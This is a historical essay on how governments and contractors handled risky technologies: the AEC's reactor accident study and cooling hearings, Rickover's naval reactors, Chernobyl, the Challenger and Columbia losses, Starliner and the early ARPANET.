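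The Act also gave the coal industry a good argument that reactors as safe as the AEC said they were would not need public insurance. In 1964, as Congress prepared to debate an extension of the Act, Holifield casually asked the AEC to update the Brookhaven study, and the AEC agreed. Some officials expected more reassuring results because engineers had learned a lot in seven years, but the new reactors were several times larger and would hold correspondingly more radioactive material.

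The Brookhaven team assumed, as in 1957, that every safety system failed and that the building around the reactor broke open. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. The contaminated area could be the size of Pennsylvania, and the team later put the damage at $17 billion. AEC staff hired the Planning Research Corporation to find a probability low enough to offset these figures. Its analysts had data from about 1,500 reactor-years of American experience, and could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor-year.

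That figure agrees with a standard calculation. If each reactor has a yearly chance *p* of a catastrophe, the chance of no catastrophe in 1,500 reactor-years is (1 − *p*) to the power of 1,500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about one in 500. With a hundred reactors, that risk would mean a catastrophe about every five years. The analysts thought the true risk was much smaller, and expert estimates went as low as one in a billion, but the operating record was not enough to distinguish between these levels of risk.

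The results were awkward for the AEC, which needed the danger to be large enough to justify the insurance but small enough not to frighten the public. Industry representatives urged it not to publish the study. Commissioner John Palfrey wanted it released. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors near cities because their safety systems were reliable, while arguing that manufacturers still needed protection in case those systems failed. He told his colleagues that the risk would seem "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies to carry.

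In June 1965 the AEC sent Congress a two-page letter stating that damage from a reactor accident could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate, but it gave no figures. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, had first shown a draft to Holifield, who approved it. Another commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal to print nothing about the study. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the study came out in 1973 after the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy organisation, made a freedom of information request. The AEC had been able to withhold it without classifying it because the report was never finished and the one congressional committee that oversaw the agency wanted nuclear power as much as the agency did.

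### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive products of fission keep decaying. In a large power reactor, this decay heat starts at around 200 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if a big pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. Engineers had been confident that the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, would hold the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. In 1967, an AEC task force concluded that a melted core in the larger reactors might break through it. Public safety now depended on the emergency core cooling system, the pumps and tanks that flood the fuel with water after a pipe breaks.

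Nobody had tested such a system at realistic scale. In the 1960s the AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho to do so, but it moved money from this and other safety research to the breeder reactor, which Seaborg called "a priority national goal". Reactor orders went ahead without the test results, and between 1963 and 1969 the AEC approved construction of 38 reactors larger than the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, which began operating only in 1969.

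In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho drained the water from an electrically heated model core nine inches long and then injected the emergency coolant. Steam pressure held the coolant back, and about 90% of it ran out of the broken pipe without reaching the core. The engineers' calculations, which were the main evidence that emergency cooling would work in real reactors, had not predicted this result. The test did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a power reactor in size and layout.

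The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and from its congressional committee while it wrote new rules. It published interim rules in June 1971, which forced some utilities to run their reactors at lower power. Critics and some scientists in the AEC's laboratories doubted that the rules were adequate. Starting in early 1972, the agency held 135 days of public hearings over a year and a half, which produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The hearings led to modest changes, including a lower temperature limit for the metal tubes around the fuel. When researchers finally tested emergency cooling in the Idaho reactor with nuclear fuel, in December 1978, it worked better than the models had predicted. The AEC's engineers seem to have been right about the hardware, but they did not know that in 1971, and the agency had delayed the experiment that could have shown it.

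### Splitting the agency

The AEC also lost in court in July 1971, when a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, told industry leaders in October that the agency would no longer fight their political and commercial battles and would act as a referee.

Safety was only one reason for splitting up the AEC. After the Arab oil embargo, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and presumably do it faster. President Gerald Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over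 the laboratories and the promotion of nuclear energy. Fewer than 2,000 of the AEC's roughly 8,300 employees went to the NRC.

Opponents of a government takeover of AI have since used the AEC as a warning, as James Erwin of the lobby group Americans for Tax Reform did in The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*. The warning fits the AEC's weapons work better than its civilian work, where private companies owned most of the power reactors and pressed the agency to suppress the accident study. The AEC struggled as a regulator because it needed the companies it regulated to succeed.

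### Lock-in

By the time of the split, nearly all American power reactors were light-water reactors. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so they split uranium more readily, and a coolant to carry away heat. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Canada's reactors used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and Britain and France used graphite with gas cooling. Ordinary water absorbs more neutrons than heavy water or graphite, so light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which the United States was then best placed to supply.

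Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water won because of a head start rather than its merits. His theory concerns technologies that improve with use. Builders learn from each plant, which makes the next one cheaper and reassures the next buyer. He cites one estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cut it by a further 4%. A design with a small early lead therefore attracts more orders, which lengthens its lead. A rival that would have been better after the same number of plants is never built often enough for its advantage to appear.

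Light-water reactors got their lead from the US Navy. Captain Hyman Rickover chose them for submarines, which need a compact reactor. When the government shelved his project for an aircraft carrier reactor, he redirected the work to a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began supplying electricity in December 1957. The AEC had wanted more research before building it. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more, and the naval contractor Westinghouse and its rival General Electric had a growing business in power reactors. Both companies then sold complete plants at fixed prices, losing hundreds of millions of dollars to win the market. American subsidies helped spread light-water reactors to Europe because they applied only to reactor types already tested in the United States.

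It is harder to establish whether light water was the worse technology. Cowan's figures on reliability favour heavy water, but light water looks much better if each country is weighted equally, because Belgium and Sweden ran their plants so well. A light-water design had the lowest projected costs in a 1954 comparison, although the engineer who made the comparison thought the gap might be within the margin of error. There is stronger evidence that nobody chose light water for power stations after comparing full-sized alternatives. In 1968 the largest light-water plant that had run for a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average plant ordered that year was to produce 926.

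Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to steer when it is young. The state did steer nuclear power early, but towards a design suited to submarines. Public money could also sustain an alternative. Canada's government-owned reactor company stayed with heavy-water reactors and built a working fleet of them.

### Rickover's navy

The Navy's reactors are also the best evidence that a secretive state programme can handle a dangerous technology safely. Since the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, the Navy has accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without damage to a reactor core or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

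Rickover ran the programme, known as Naval Reactors, for more than thirty years, until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, so one office was responsible for each reactor from its design to its disposal. He personally interviewed officers being considered to run the reactors and rejected many. Recruits trained on working reactors on land before they went to sea. His representatives at shipyards and contractors' plants reported directly to him instead of to the managers they worked beside, and ship captains had to write to him about problems. Examiners boarded the ships regularly and could find a crew unfit to operate its reactor. His designs left wide safety margins, and he was reluctant to accept new designs without long testing.

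Naval Reactors had a dual mandate as complete as the AEC's. It built the reactors and set their safety standards, and the NRC has never licensed them. But Rickover did not have to persuade reluctant companies to buy reactors, and he did not depend on the goodwill of the firms he inspected. He would also have been personally responsible for a failure, and his crews lived close to the reactors. He was popular in Congress and had little trouble getting money from it, so he seldom had to trade safety against cost as a utility would.

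The loss of the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, with 129 people aboard, qualifies this record. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a piping failure was the probable cause, but the reactor had apparently shut down, leaving the crew without the power to drive to the surface. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures to allow a faster restart. The program's success also depended heavily on Rickover's methods, and few governments could count on finding someone like him. After he retired, President Ronald Reagan issued an order that preserved the program's structure and gave Rickover's successors eight-year terms.

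The Soviet navy was also state-funded and secret, and ran the same kind of ships. A coolant leak on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight crewmen within weeks, another reactor accident killed sailors on the K-27 in 1968, and an explosion during refuelling killed ten people near Vladivostok in 1985. Public funding and secrecy therefore cannot explain the difference between the two navies' safety records.

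### Chernobyl and Three Mile Island

The Soviet state also designed, owned and ran the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine. Its reactors used graphite as the moderator and water as the coolant. In a light-water reactor, boiling away the water removes the moderator and slows the reaction. At Chernobyl the graphite stayed in place and losing the water mainly removed a neutron absorber, so at low power the reaction sped up.

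The control rods had a second flaw. They had graphite sections beneath their absorbing parts, and a rod entering from its highest position first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly increased the reaction there. Engineers had observed this in 1983 when starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers knew, but did not fix the rods or properly warn the operators at Chernobyl. A partial meltdown near Leningrad in 1975 had also given evidence that the design was unstable, but the authorities had kept the accident secret.

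On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were running a delayed safety test at very low power, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn, and had broken several rules. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods went in together, the power surged, and the reactor exploded. The reactor had no full containment building. About thirty people died within months, and UN agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed might eventually die from the radiation. Soviet officials at first blamed the operators. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their earlier account and gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to the failure to share what the designers knew.

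Private ownership had not prevented a similar failure in the United States. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to warn its other customers. The company had not done so by 28 March 1979, when the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About half the core melted, but the containment building held. A presidential commission found that the NRC still had some of the AEC's promotional attitude four years after the split.

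Within nine months the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, and he brought in people and methods from Rickover's navy. INPO's inspectors grade each plant and show the grades to the heads of all the companies, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. The companies accepted this because another meltdown anywhere could close all their plants. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s, although the NRC had also tightened its rules. INPO does not publish its grades, and it relies on the NRC's power to shut a plant if the company ignores INPO's advice.

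### Two studies of owners and incentives

The broadest evidence on ownership is an environmental study by Konisky and Teodoro, in which public facilities did worse than private ones. But the study did not measure reactor safety, and it compared different facilities instead of following individual plants through a change of owner. Public and private plants may differ in age, fuel or location in ways that the statistics miss.

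The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company, is a single case of public ownership in nuclear power. At its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. Ten years later TVA shut all five of its operating reactors over safety problems and needed the NRC's approval to restart them. One stayed shut until 2007. The NRC could credibly keep the reactors closed because TVA also had coal plants and dams, and the NRC did not answer to TVA.

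Hausman examined a different change, the sale of 48 of the country's 103 power reactors by utilities to independent producers from the late 1990s, when many states deregulated electricity. Most of the sellers already belonged to private shareholders, although they were called "public utilities", an American term for companies that serve the public. The sales changed how a reactor's owner earned money. State regulators had set a utility's prices to cover its costs plus a return, so an idle reactor cost its shareholders little. The new owners sold power at market prices and earned nothing from a reactor while it was shut.

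Some policymakers feared that the buyers would cut corners on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change at sold reactors after their sale with the change over the same period at unsold reactors. This largely removes the effect of industry-wide trends such as stricter rules. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, the regulator's enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses. She found that after the sales, safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity. Her summary for a general audience, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Her explanation is that a safety incident can shut a reactor, which now costs its owner money.

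The sales were not random. They happened mostly in states that chose to deregulate, and many reactors went to companies that already ran several, so experience may account for some of the gain. The NRC also regulated both groups throughout. The measures cover fairly common events, because no American reactor melted down in those years. A company's losses from a catastrophe are limited by its liability cap and its assets, so the incentive Hausman describes is weakest for the accidents the Brookhaven scientists studied.

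The cost of a shutdown can also work against safety. In late 2001 the private owner of Davis-Besse persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection that would have required stopping the reactor. When workers looked in early 2002, they found that acid from the cooling water had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining less than a centimetre thick was holding the pressure. The company later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over what it had told the regulator.

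## Human spaceflight

NASA, the American civilian space agency, owned every spacecraft in which it launched people from 1961 until the Space Shuttle retired in 2011. Contractors built the vehicles, but NASA controlled the designs, ran the flights and decided when a vehicle was safe. Since 2020 it has sent most of its astronauts to the International Space Station in privately owned capsules. Taxpayers have funded both arrangements, so comparing them can show the effects of ownership and contract terms, but not what would happen without public money.

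### The bargain behind the Shuttle

After the Moon landings, NASA wanted a fully reusable shuttle, which would have cost around $10 billion to develop. President Richard Nixon's budget office would allow about half that. NASA won the Air Force's support by agreeing to a cargo bay 60 feet long and to larger wings, which could carry the orbiter far to either side of its path during descent but needed more heat shielding. NASA also hired economists, who calculated that the Shuttle would pay for itself if it flew often enough to replace almost every other American rocket. According to GAO, NASA originally planned up to 60 flights a year.

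To stay within the budget, NASA gave up full reusability. It put the fuel in a disposable tank beside the orbiter, which left the heat shield in the path of anything that fell off the tank. It also chose solid-fuel boosters, which were cheaper to develop than liquid-fuel ones but could not be shut down once lit. The first four flights carried ejection seats for a crew of two. Later crews had no way to escape while the boosters were firing.

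### Challenger

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, traced the accident back to the booster contract. NASA awarded the contract in 1973 to Thiokol, the lowest bidder. Evaluators had ranked Thiokol's design last among the four bidders, but the selection officials thought its technical faults would be easy to correct.

Each booster was a stack of steel cases, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint against the burning gas inside. In a 1977 test a joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. His branch chief repeated the objection in memos in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply to either.

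On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas ate into an O-ring in a booster joint. The designers had not expected the gas to touch the rings. Managers responded by raising the amount of damage they would accept. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as one with no backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle. After further damage in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, which Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived for six flights in a row. That summer the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo, published by the Online Ethics Center, that they risked losing a flight.

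NASA was planning for 24 shuttle flights a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that the agency had not provided the resources to reach that rate, and that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained the system.

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to fall well below freezing overnight. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. That evening Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous flight, which had also had the worst leakage past a seal. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, and seals had also leaked on a warm-weather launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that such a limit might ground the Shuttle until April.

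Thiokol's managers left the call for thirty minutes after asking for five. The most senior of them, Jerry Mason, told the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position and the managers approved the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching. Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that a booster was ready, but that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody mentioned the argument to the two officials above Marshall who controlled the launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

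The Commission concluded that those officials would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts. It also blamed the country's reliance on one launcher for "relentless pressure" to fly more often, in a passage that NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reprints. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had another explanation, the normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes this as a process in which people gradually redefined an anomaly as normal. Managers could then drift towards disaster without hiding anything, and passing more warnings up the chain might not have saved the crew.

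The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000.

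Feynman also objected to how managers reasoned from past success. Gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way to the point where the seal would fail, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. He compared this to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. The beam was not supposed to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor.

Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, although he allowed that they may have believed their own figure. The engineers' estimates were much closer to the actual loss rate, which was two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. NASA later estimated that the risk of loss on the earliest flights had been around 1 in 10.

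### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint and resumed flights after 32 months. The second loss came from a different part with a similar history. Insulating foam had fallen off the external tank and hit the orbiter since the first flights, although the design rules did not allow any such impacts. Managers came to treat them as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece broke off and dented a booster, and NASA kept flying while it studied the cause.

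On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after lift-off, a piece of foam weighing around 1.7 pounds struck the left wing of the orbiter *Columbia*. Engineers who saw the film tried three times to get military images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests and cancelled one that had already reached the Defense Department. Analysts estimated the damage with a formula calibrated on fragments hundreds of times smaller, and managers concluded that the crew was safe. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and *Columbia* broke up over Texas, killing all seven crew members.

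The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, under the retired admiral Harold Gehman, had a piece of foam fired at a wing panel, and the foam punched a hole about 16 inches across. The board concluded that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. Managers were working to a deadline of February 2004 for a space station component, and one manager's screensaver counted down to it. Like Thiokol's engineers, those worried about the wing had to prove that it was unsafe. The Shuttle's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and the board also pointed to the role of the politicians who funded it. It found that NASA had never made its safety office as independent as the Rogers Commission intended, and recommended a technical authority that was not responsible for schedules or costs.

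### Open and hidden inquiries

The public knows about these failures because both inquiries published their evidence, including what Mulloy and Lund told investigators. At a televised hearing, Feynman dipped a piece of O-ring rubber in iced water to show that it became less elastic when cold. But this openness came after the deaths. Ray and his colleagues had been writing warnings for more than eight years before *Challenger* was destroyed, and outsiders had seen almost none of them.

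The Soviet state also owned its rockets, and it hid its worst disaster for decades. On 24 October 1960 a prototype R-16 missile stood fully fuelled on its pad at the Baikonur launch site. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, wanted it to fly before the anniversary of the Revolution in November, so he had crews repair it without draining the fuel. The second-stage engine fired, and the explosion killed Nedelin and scores of others. Estimates of the death toll range from about 75 to more than 120. The government announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash and did not admit the truth until 1989.

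Accidents involving privately owned spacecraft can also be investigated openly. When Virgin Galactic's privately financed *SpaceShipTwo* broke up on a test flight in 2014, killing its co-pilot, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated and published its findings. It faulted the builder for not guarding against a single human error, and the aviation regulator for waiving hazard-analysis requirements.

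### Changing course

President John F. Kennedy committed the United States in 1961 to landing on the Moon before the decade ended. On 20 September 1963 he tried to change the programme's purpose by proposing to the United Nations that the Americans and Soviets go together, which would have shared the cost and built on that summer's treaty limiting nuclear tests. The Soviets did not accept. Congress used its power over NASA's funding to prevent Kennedy from redirecting the programme, barring spending on a joint landing without its consent. Kennedy told NASA on 12 November to draw up proposals for cooperation anyway, but he was assassinated ten days later, and Lyndon Johnson kept to the original goal.

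After the *Columbia* accident, President George W. Bush decided to retire the Shuttle and return to the Moon with a programme called Constellation, which would build two new rockets and a capsule. In 2009 a review panel under the aerospace executive Norman Augustine found that Constellation needed about $3 billion more a year. President Barack Obama proposed cancelling it in 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion, because of its cost rather than any harm it had done.

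Congress kept parts of the Constellation programme alive, unlike the American supersonic airliner, which it had let die in 1971. A law enacted in October 2010 required NASA to build a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, and to reuse Shuttle and Constellation contracts, workers and parts where practicable. The Orion capsule also survived. Legislators from the contractors' states led the effort, and critics called the rocket the Senate Launch System. It uses the Shuttle's main engines and longer versions of its solid boosters. The law set a target of the end of 2016, but the rocket first flew in November 2022. NASA's inspector general estimated that each early launch would cost $4.1 billion, including Orion and the ground equipment.

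### Buying rides

NASA's Commercial Crew programme, which began in 2010 to provide trips to the space station, awarded contracts in September 2014 worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX. The companies would own their capsules and sell NASA the rides. NASA had paid Thiokol's costs plus a fee, as it does with the main contractors on the Space Launch System, but the new contracts set fixed prices. NASA paid in stages as each company met agreed milestones, and the companies had to absorb any overruns.

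NASA kept the power to certify each capsule before it could carry astronauts on regular missions. It also required that the chance of losing a crew on a 210-day mission be no more than 1 in 270. This was a change from the Shuttle program, whose managers had dismissed numerical probabilities in favour of what they called engineering judgment. NASA estimated the risk for SpaceX's first crewed flight at 1 in 276.

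Estimates of the risk of losing a crew come from models of the failures that engineers already know about. By the calculation used for reactor accidents in the 1960s, it would take about 800 flights without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the true risk was below 1 in 270. Before Boeing's first crewed flight, the estimated risk for its capsule was reportedly about 1 in 295, slightly lower than SpaceX's.

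In April 2019 a SpaceX Crew Dragon capsule exploded on a test stand, six weeks after returning from an uncrewed trip to the International Space Station. SpaceX traced the explosion to a leaking valve and replaced the part. In January 2020 it tested Crew Dragon's escape system in flight, which Boeing chose not to do with its own capsule. Crew Dragon carried its first astronauts that May and has since made about twenty crewed flights without a death.

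### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first flight, without a crew, in December 2019. A clock error made it fire its thrusters at the wrong time, and it did not reach the International Space Station. In 2021 Boeing called off a launch because 13 of the 24 valves controlling the oxidizer (the chemical that burns the fuel) had stuck. The capsule reached the station in May 2022, but three thrusters failed on the way.

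Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew Starliner in June 2024. Five thrusters shut off as the capsule approached the station, and it could no longer move forward or fully control its direction. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. After months of argument, NASA brought the capsule home empty that September, and the astronauts returned in a Dragon in March 2025.

NASA published a 312-page investigation of the flight in February 2026, based partly on 66 interviews. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the investigators named three root causes, all of them organisational. NASA's hands-off approach early in the programme left it knowing too little about the spacecraft. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so thrusters ran in conditions Boeing had not tested them for. And the programme accepted more risk because its culture put so much weight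 on having two successful providers.

NASA and Boeing had seen thrusters fail on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights. In a letter to staff published by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the earlier investigations often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as unexplained. SpaceQ (2026) reported that the capsule also lacked the required backups for the engine burn that brings it out of orbit, a flaw that dated from early development but was not identified until shortly before the crewed launch. In the five years before that launch, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date.

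Some participants felt that NASA's engineers had to prove Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. The burden of proof had shifted in the same way before both Shuttle losses, under a quite different contract. Interviewees described shouting in meetings while the astronauts were still in orbit, and one said that opposing the majority felt like pushing a rock uphill.

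NASA did not declare a mishap at the time, and the programme first investigated itself. In February the agency reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which includes both Shuttle losses but also any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage. Isaacman accepted much of the blame for NASA, which had approved the vehicle and launched the crew. But the published report has large redactions in its technical sections, some made at Boeing's direction. By contrast, NASA owned the Shuttle's designs, so the Rogers Commission could print diagrams of the joint that failed.

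Later work has explained most of the thruster trouble. Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, reports that heat turned some of the oxidizer to vapour and made valve seals swell, which restricted the flow. Boeing is adding heat barriers and redesigning the valve. An uncrewed flight is due in January 2027.

### Money, contract or certifier

Boeing and SpaceX both had public money, fixed-price contracts and the same certifier, so none of these alone can explain why one capsule worked and the other did not. Boeing had the larger contract, but SpaceX had been flying cargo to the station on an earlier Dragon since 2012, which let it find faults without risking a crew.

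NASA also seems to have watched SpaceX more closely than Boeing. In 2020 Steve Stich, who managed the programme, said it was natural to have spent more time on SpaceX's unfamiliar methods and admitted that NASA may not have spent enough on Boeing's traditional ones. Close attention from a customer that can refuse certification may have helped SpaceX. NASA knew far more about the Shuttle because it owned it, but its managers still launched *Challenger*.

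Fixed prices have mixed effects. Boeing has lost around $2 billion on Starliner, which gave it a reason to fix the capsule but also to save money on tests. Before the 2019 flight, it tested the software in separate pieces and skipped a full run from launch to docking. A fixed price is also hard to enforce when the government badly wants the supplier to survive. NASA's inspector general found in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing an extra $287 million, and ABC News' *NASA ramps up support to get Boeing's astronaut capsule flying after fiasco* (2026) reported that NASA was putting more money into the capsule.

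The clearest case of caution was NASA's refusal to bring Wilmore and Williams home in Starliner, although Boeing considered the capsule safe. Another thruster failed on the empty flight back, and according to the investigators, one more failure in the same group would have killed anyone on board. NASA could refuse because it had two providers and could send a Dragon instead, whereas in 1986 it had no other way to launch a crew. But wanting two providers had also made NASA too tolerant of Starliner's faults.

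SpaceX plans to retire Dragon by 2030, and Emily B expects NASA to rely on Starliner alone for the International Space Station's final crews.

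## ARPANET and the early internet

In the late 1960s ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (now DARPA), was paying for computers at about thirty sites and wanted to connect them. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic rules and later managed the work at the agency, explains the problem in O'Neill's *An Interview with Vinton Cerf* (1990). Connecting every pair of thirty machines directly would have taken 435 lines, many of them across the continent, and telephone-style switching was too slow. ARPA chose packet switching, which cuts each message into short blocks that share the lines with other traffic and pass from one switch to the next.

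The agency also had military uses in mind. In a 1977 demonstration, a van on a California freeway exchanged data with a computer in Los Angeles by way of London. Later exercises with the Strategic Air Command used airborne radios to reconnect parts of a network split by a simulated nuclear attack. Cerf said the students who worked on the project did not have to think of it in military terms.

### How loosely ARPA managed

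Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a Massachusetts engineering firm, won the contract for the switches in December 1968 and delivered the first one nine months later. Good Science Project's *The Third University of Cambridge* (2024) attributes much of the project's smooth running to BBN's position midway between a university and a business.

ARPA left the protocols, the rules that computers follow to exchange data, largely to graduate students. Cerf, then a student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), recalled that they were "rank amateurs" who kept expecting some authority to arrive and tell them what to do. None came, though Larry Roberts, who ran the project at ARPA, pushed them to make decisions and sometimes sent them back to start again. His colleague Barry Wessler held annual retreats where students from different sites presented their work to him and each other.

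ARPA was informal about paperwork but paid close attention to the research. The internet project began when Robert Kahn, who had moved from BBN to ARPA, asked Cerf how computers on a radio network could talk to computers on the ARPANET. Cerf worked on the question for months before he had a contract. ARPA could also cancel projects, and Cerf had joined the ARPANET work only because the agency had cancelled his previous one.

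### Open designs, restricted access

In April 1969 Steve Crocker, a UCLA student, circulated the first Request for Comments (RFC), a technical note that invited corrections from any reader. Engineers still publish internet standards as RFCs. Vermeer contrasts them with the closed, formal procedures of older bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union.

In 1974 Cerf and Kahn published the design that became TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) addresses packets and moves them between networks, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) checks that they have all arrived and puts them in order. Cerf borrowed ideas from the French research network CYCLADES, and a CYCLADES engineer spent a year in his Stanford laboratory.

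Bob Metcalfe worked on the early design too, but he was employed by Xerox and grew tired of waiting for everyone to agree. Xerox built its own protocols, called XNS, and had them running before TCP. It kept them secret, which Cerf thought was a mistake. "We might all be using XNS instead of TCP," he told O'Neill. By the time Xerox published its specifications in the early 1980s, the Pentagon had already chosen TCP/IP.

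The network was far less open than its documents. The Defense Communications Agency, which took over its operation in 1975, ruled in 1981 that only military personnel and people working on government contracts or grants could use it. *ARPANET Newsletter* (Haughney, 1980) told users that "public" files were not public outside the network. In 1982 some users lost their access for forwarding a chain letter. Outsiders could therefore read how the ARPANET worked and build a copy, but could not join it.

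### Orders from the funder

In April 1980 the Pentagon made TCP/IP the standard for its networks. The ARPANET still ran on an older protocol, NCP, which depended on the network to deliver packets reliably and in order. That July, Major Joseph Haughney, the network's manager, told the sites to start budgeting for new software, and in March 1981 he wrote that the cutoff date was 1 January 1983 and "it will be enforced".

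In *NCP/TCP Transition Plan*, Postel (1981) told each site to begin converting its own machines from NCP to TCP by January 1982. Until the final deadline, a few relay computers would pass mail and files between machines that had switched and machines that had not. After that, any site that had not converted would drop off the network. On 1 October 1982 the operators had the network's switches reject NCP traffic for four hours. In *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, Cerf (2009) recalled that they shut NCP off twice that year "to show we could do it". He was replying to the researcher Matthias Bärwolff, who read the progress reports as showing that the conversion lasted until about the middle of 1983.

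The funder could force this change in 1983 because it controlled the switches, there were only a couple of hundred computers to convert, and their owners depended on government money. The US government failed to do the same with OSI, a rival set of protocols from the international standards bodies that it backed in the 1980s. From 1990 it required federal agencies to ask for OSI when they bought network equipment, but by then it was one customer among many. Many agencies bought TCP/IP anyway because it already worked, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. A commentator at CircleID (2019), who later worked for several of the companies that had favoured TCP/IP, recalls that these companies spent millions on lobbying and publicity to promote their side once the government had abandoned OSI.

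The Pentagon was also willing to abandon a network that was already partly working. In September 1981 it asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to compare AUTODIN II, a military data network, with an alternative based on the ARPANET. The board weighed technology, survivability, security and cost, and the Pentagon cancelled AUTODIN II the next year.

*DoD Network Newsletter No. 23* (Heiden, 1983) announced a separate military network, MILNET. Colonel Heidi Heiden wrote that the split was meant to protect the military's computers better and to let the ARPANET go back to being a small experimental network. Engineers separated the two networks at noon on 4 October 1983, according to NetForecast's *Fortieth anniversary of an internet milestone* (2023). Bridges between them carried e-mail freely but allowed other traffic only between approved pairs of computers.

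On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It infected perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet by a rough estimate, and slowed many of them until they were unusable. The Defense Communications Agency closed the bridges to MILNET, the military network, the next day, but the worm had already reached some machines there. Within weeks DARPA funded the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of flaws and warn people about them. The team could advise computer owners but had no power to make them fix anything.

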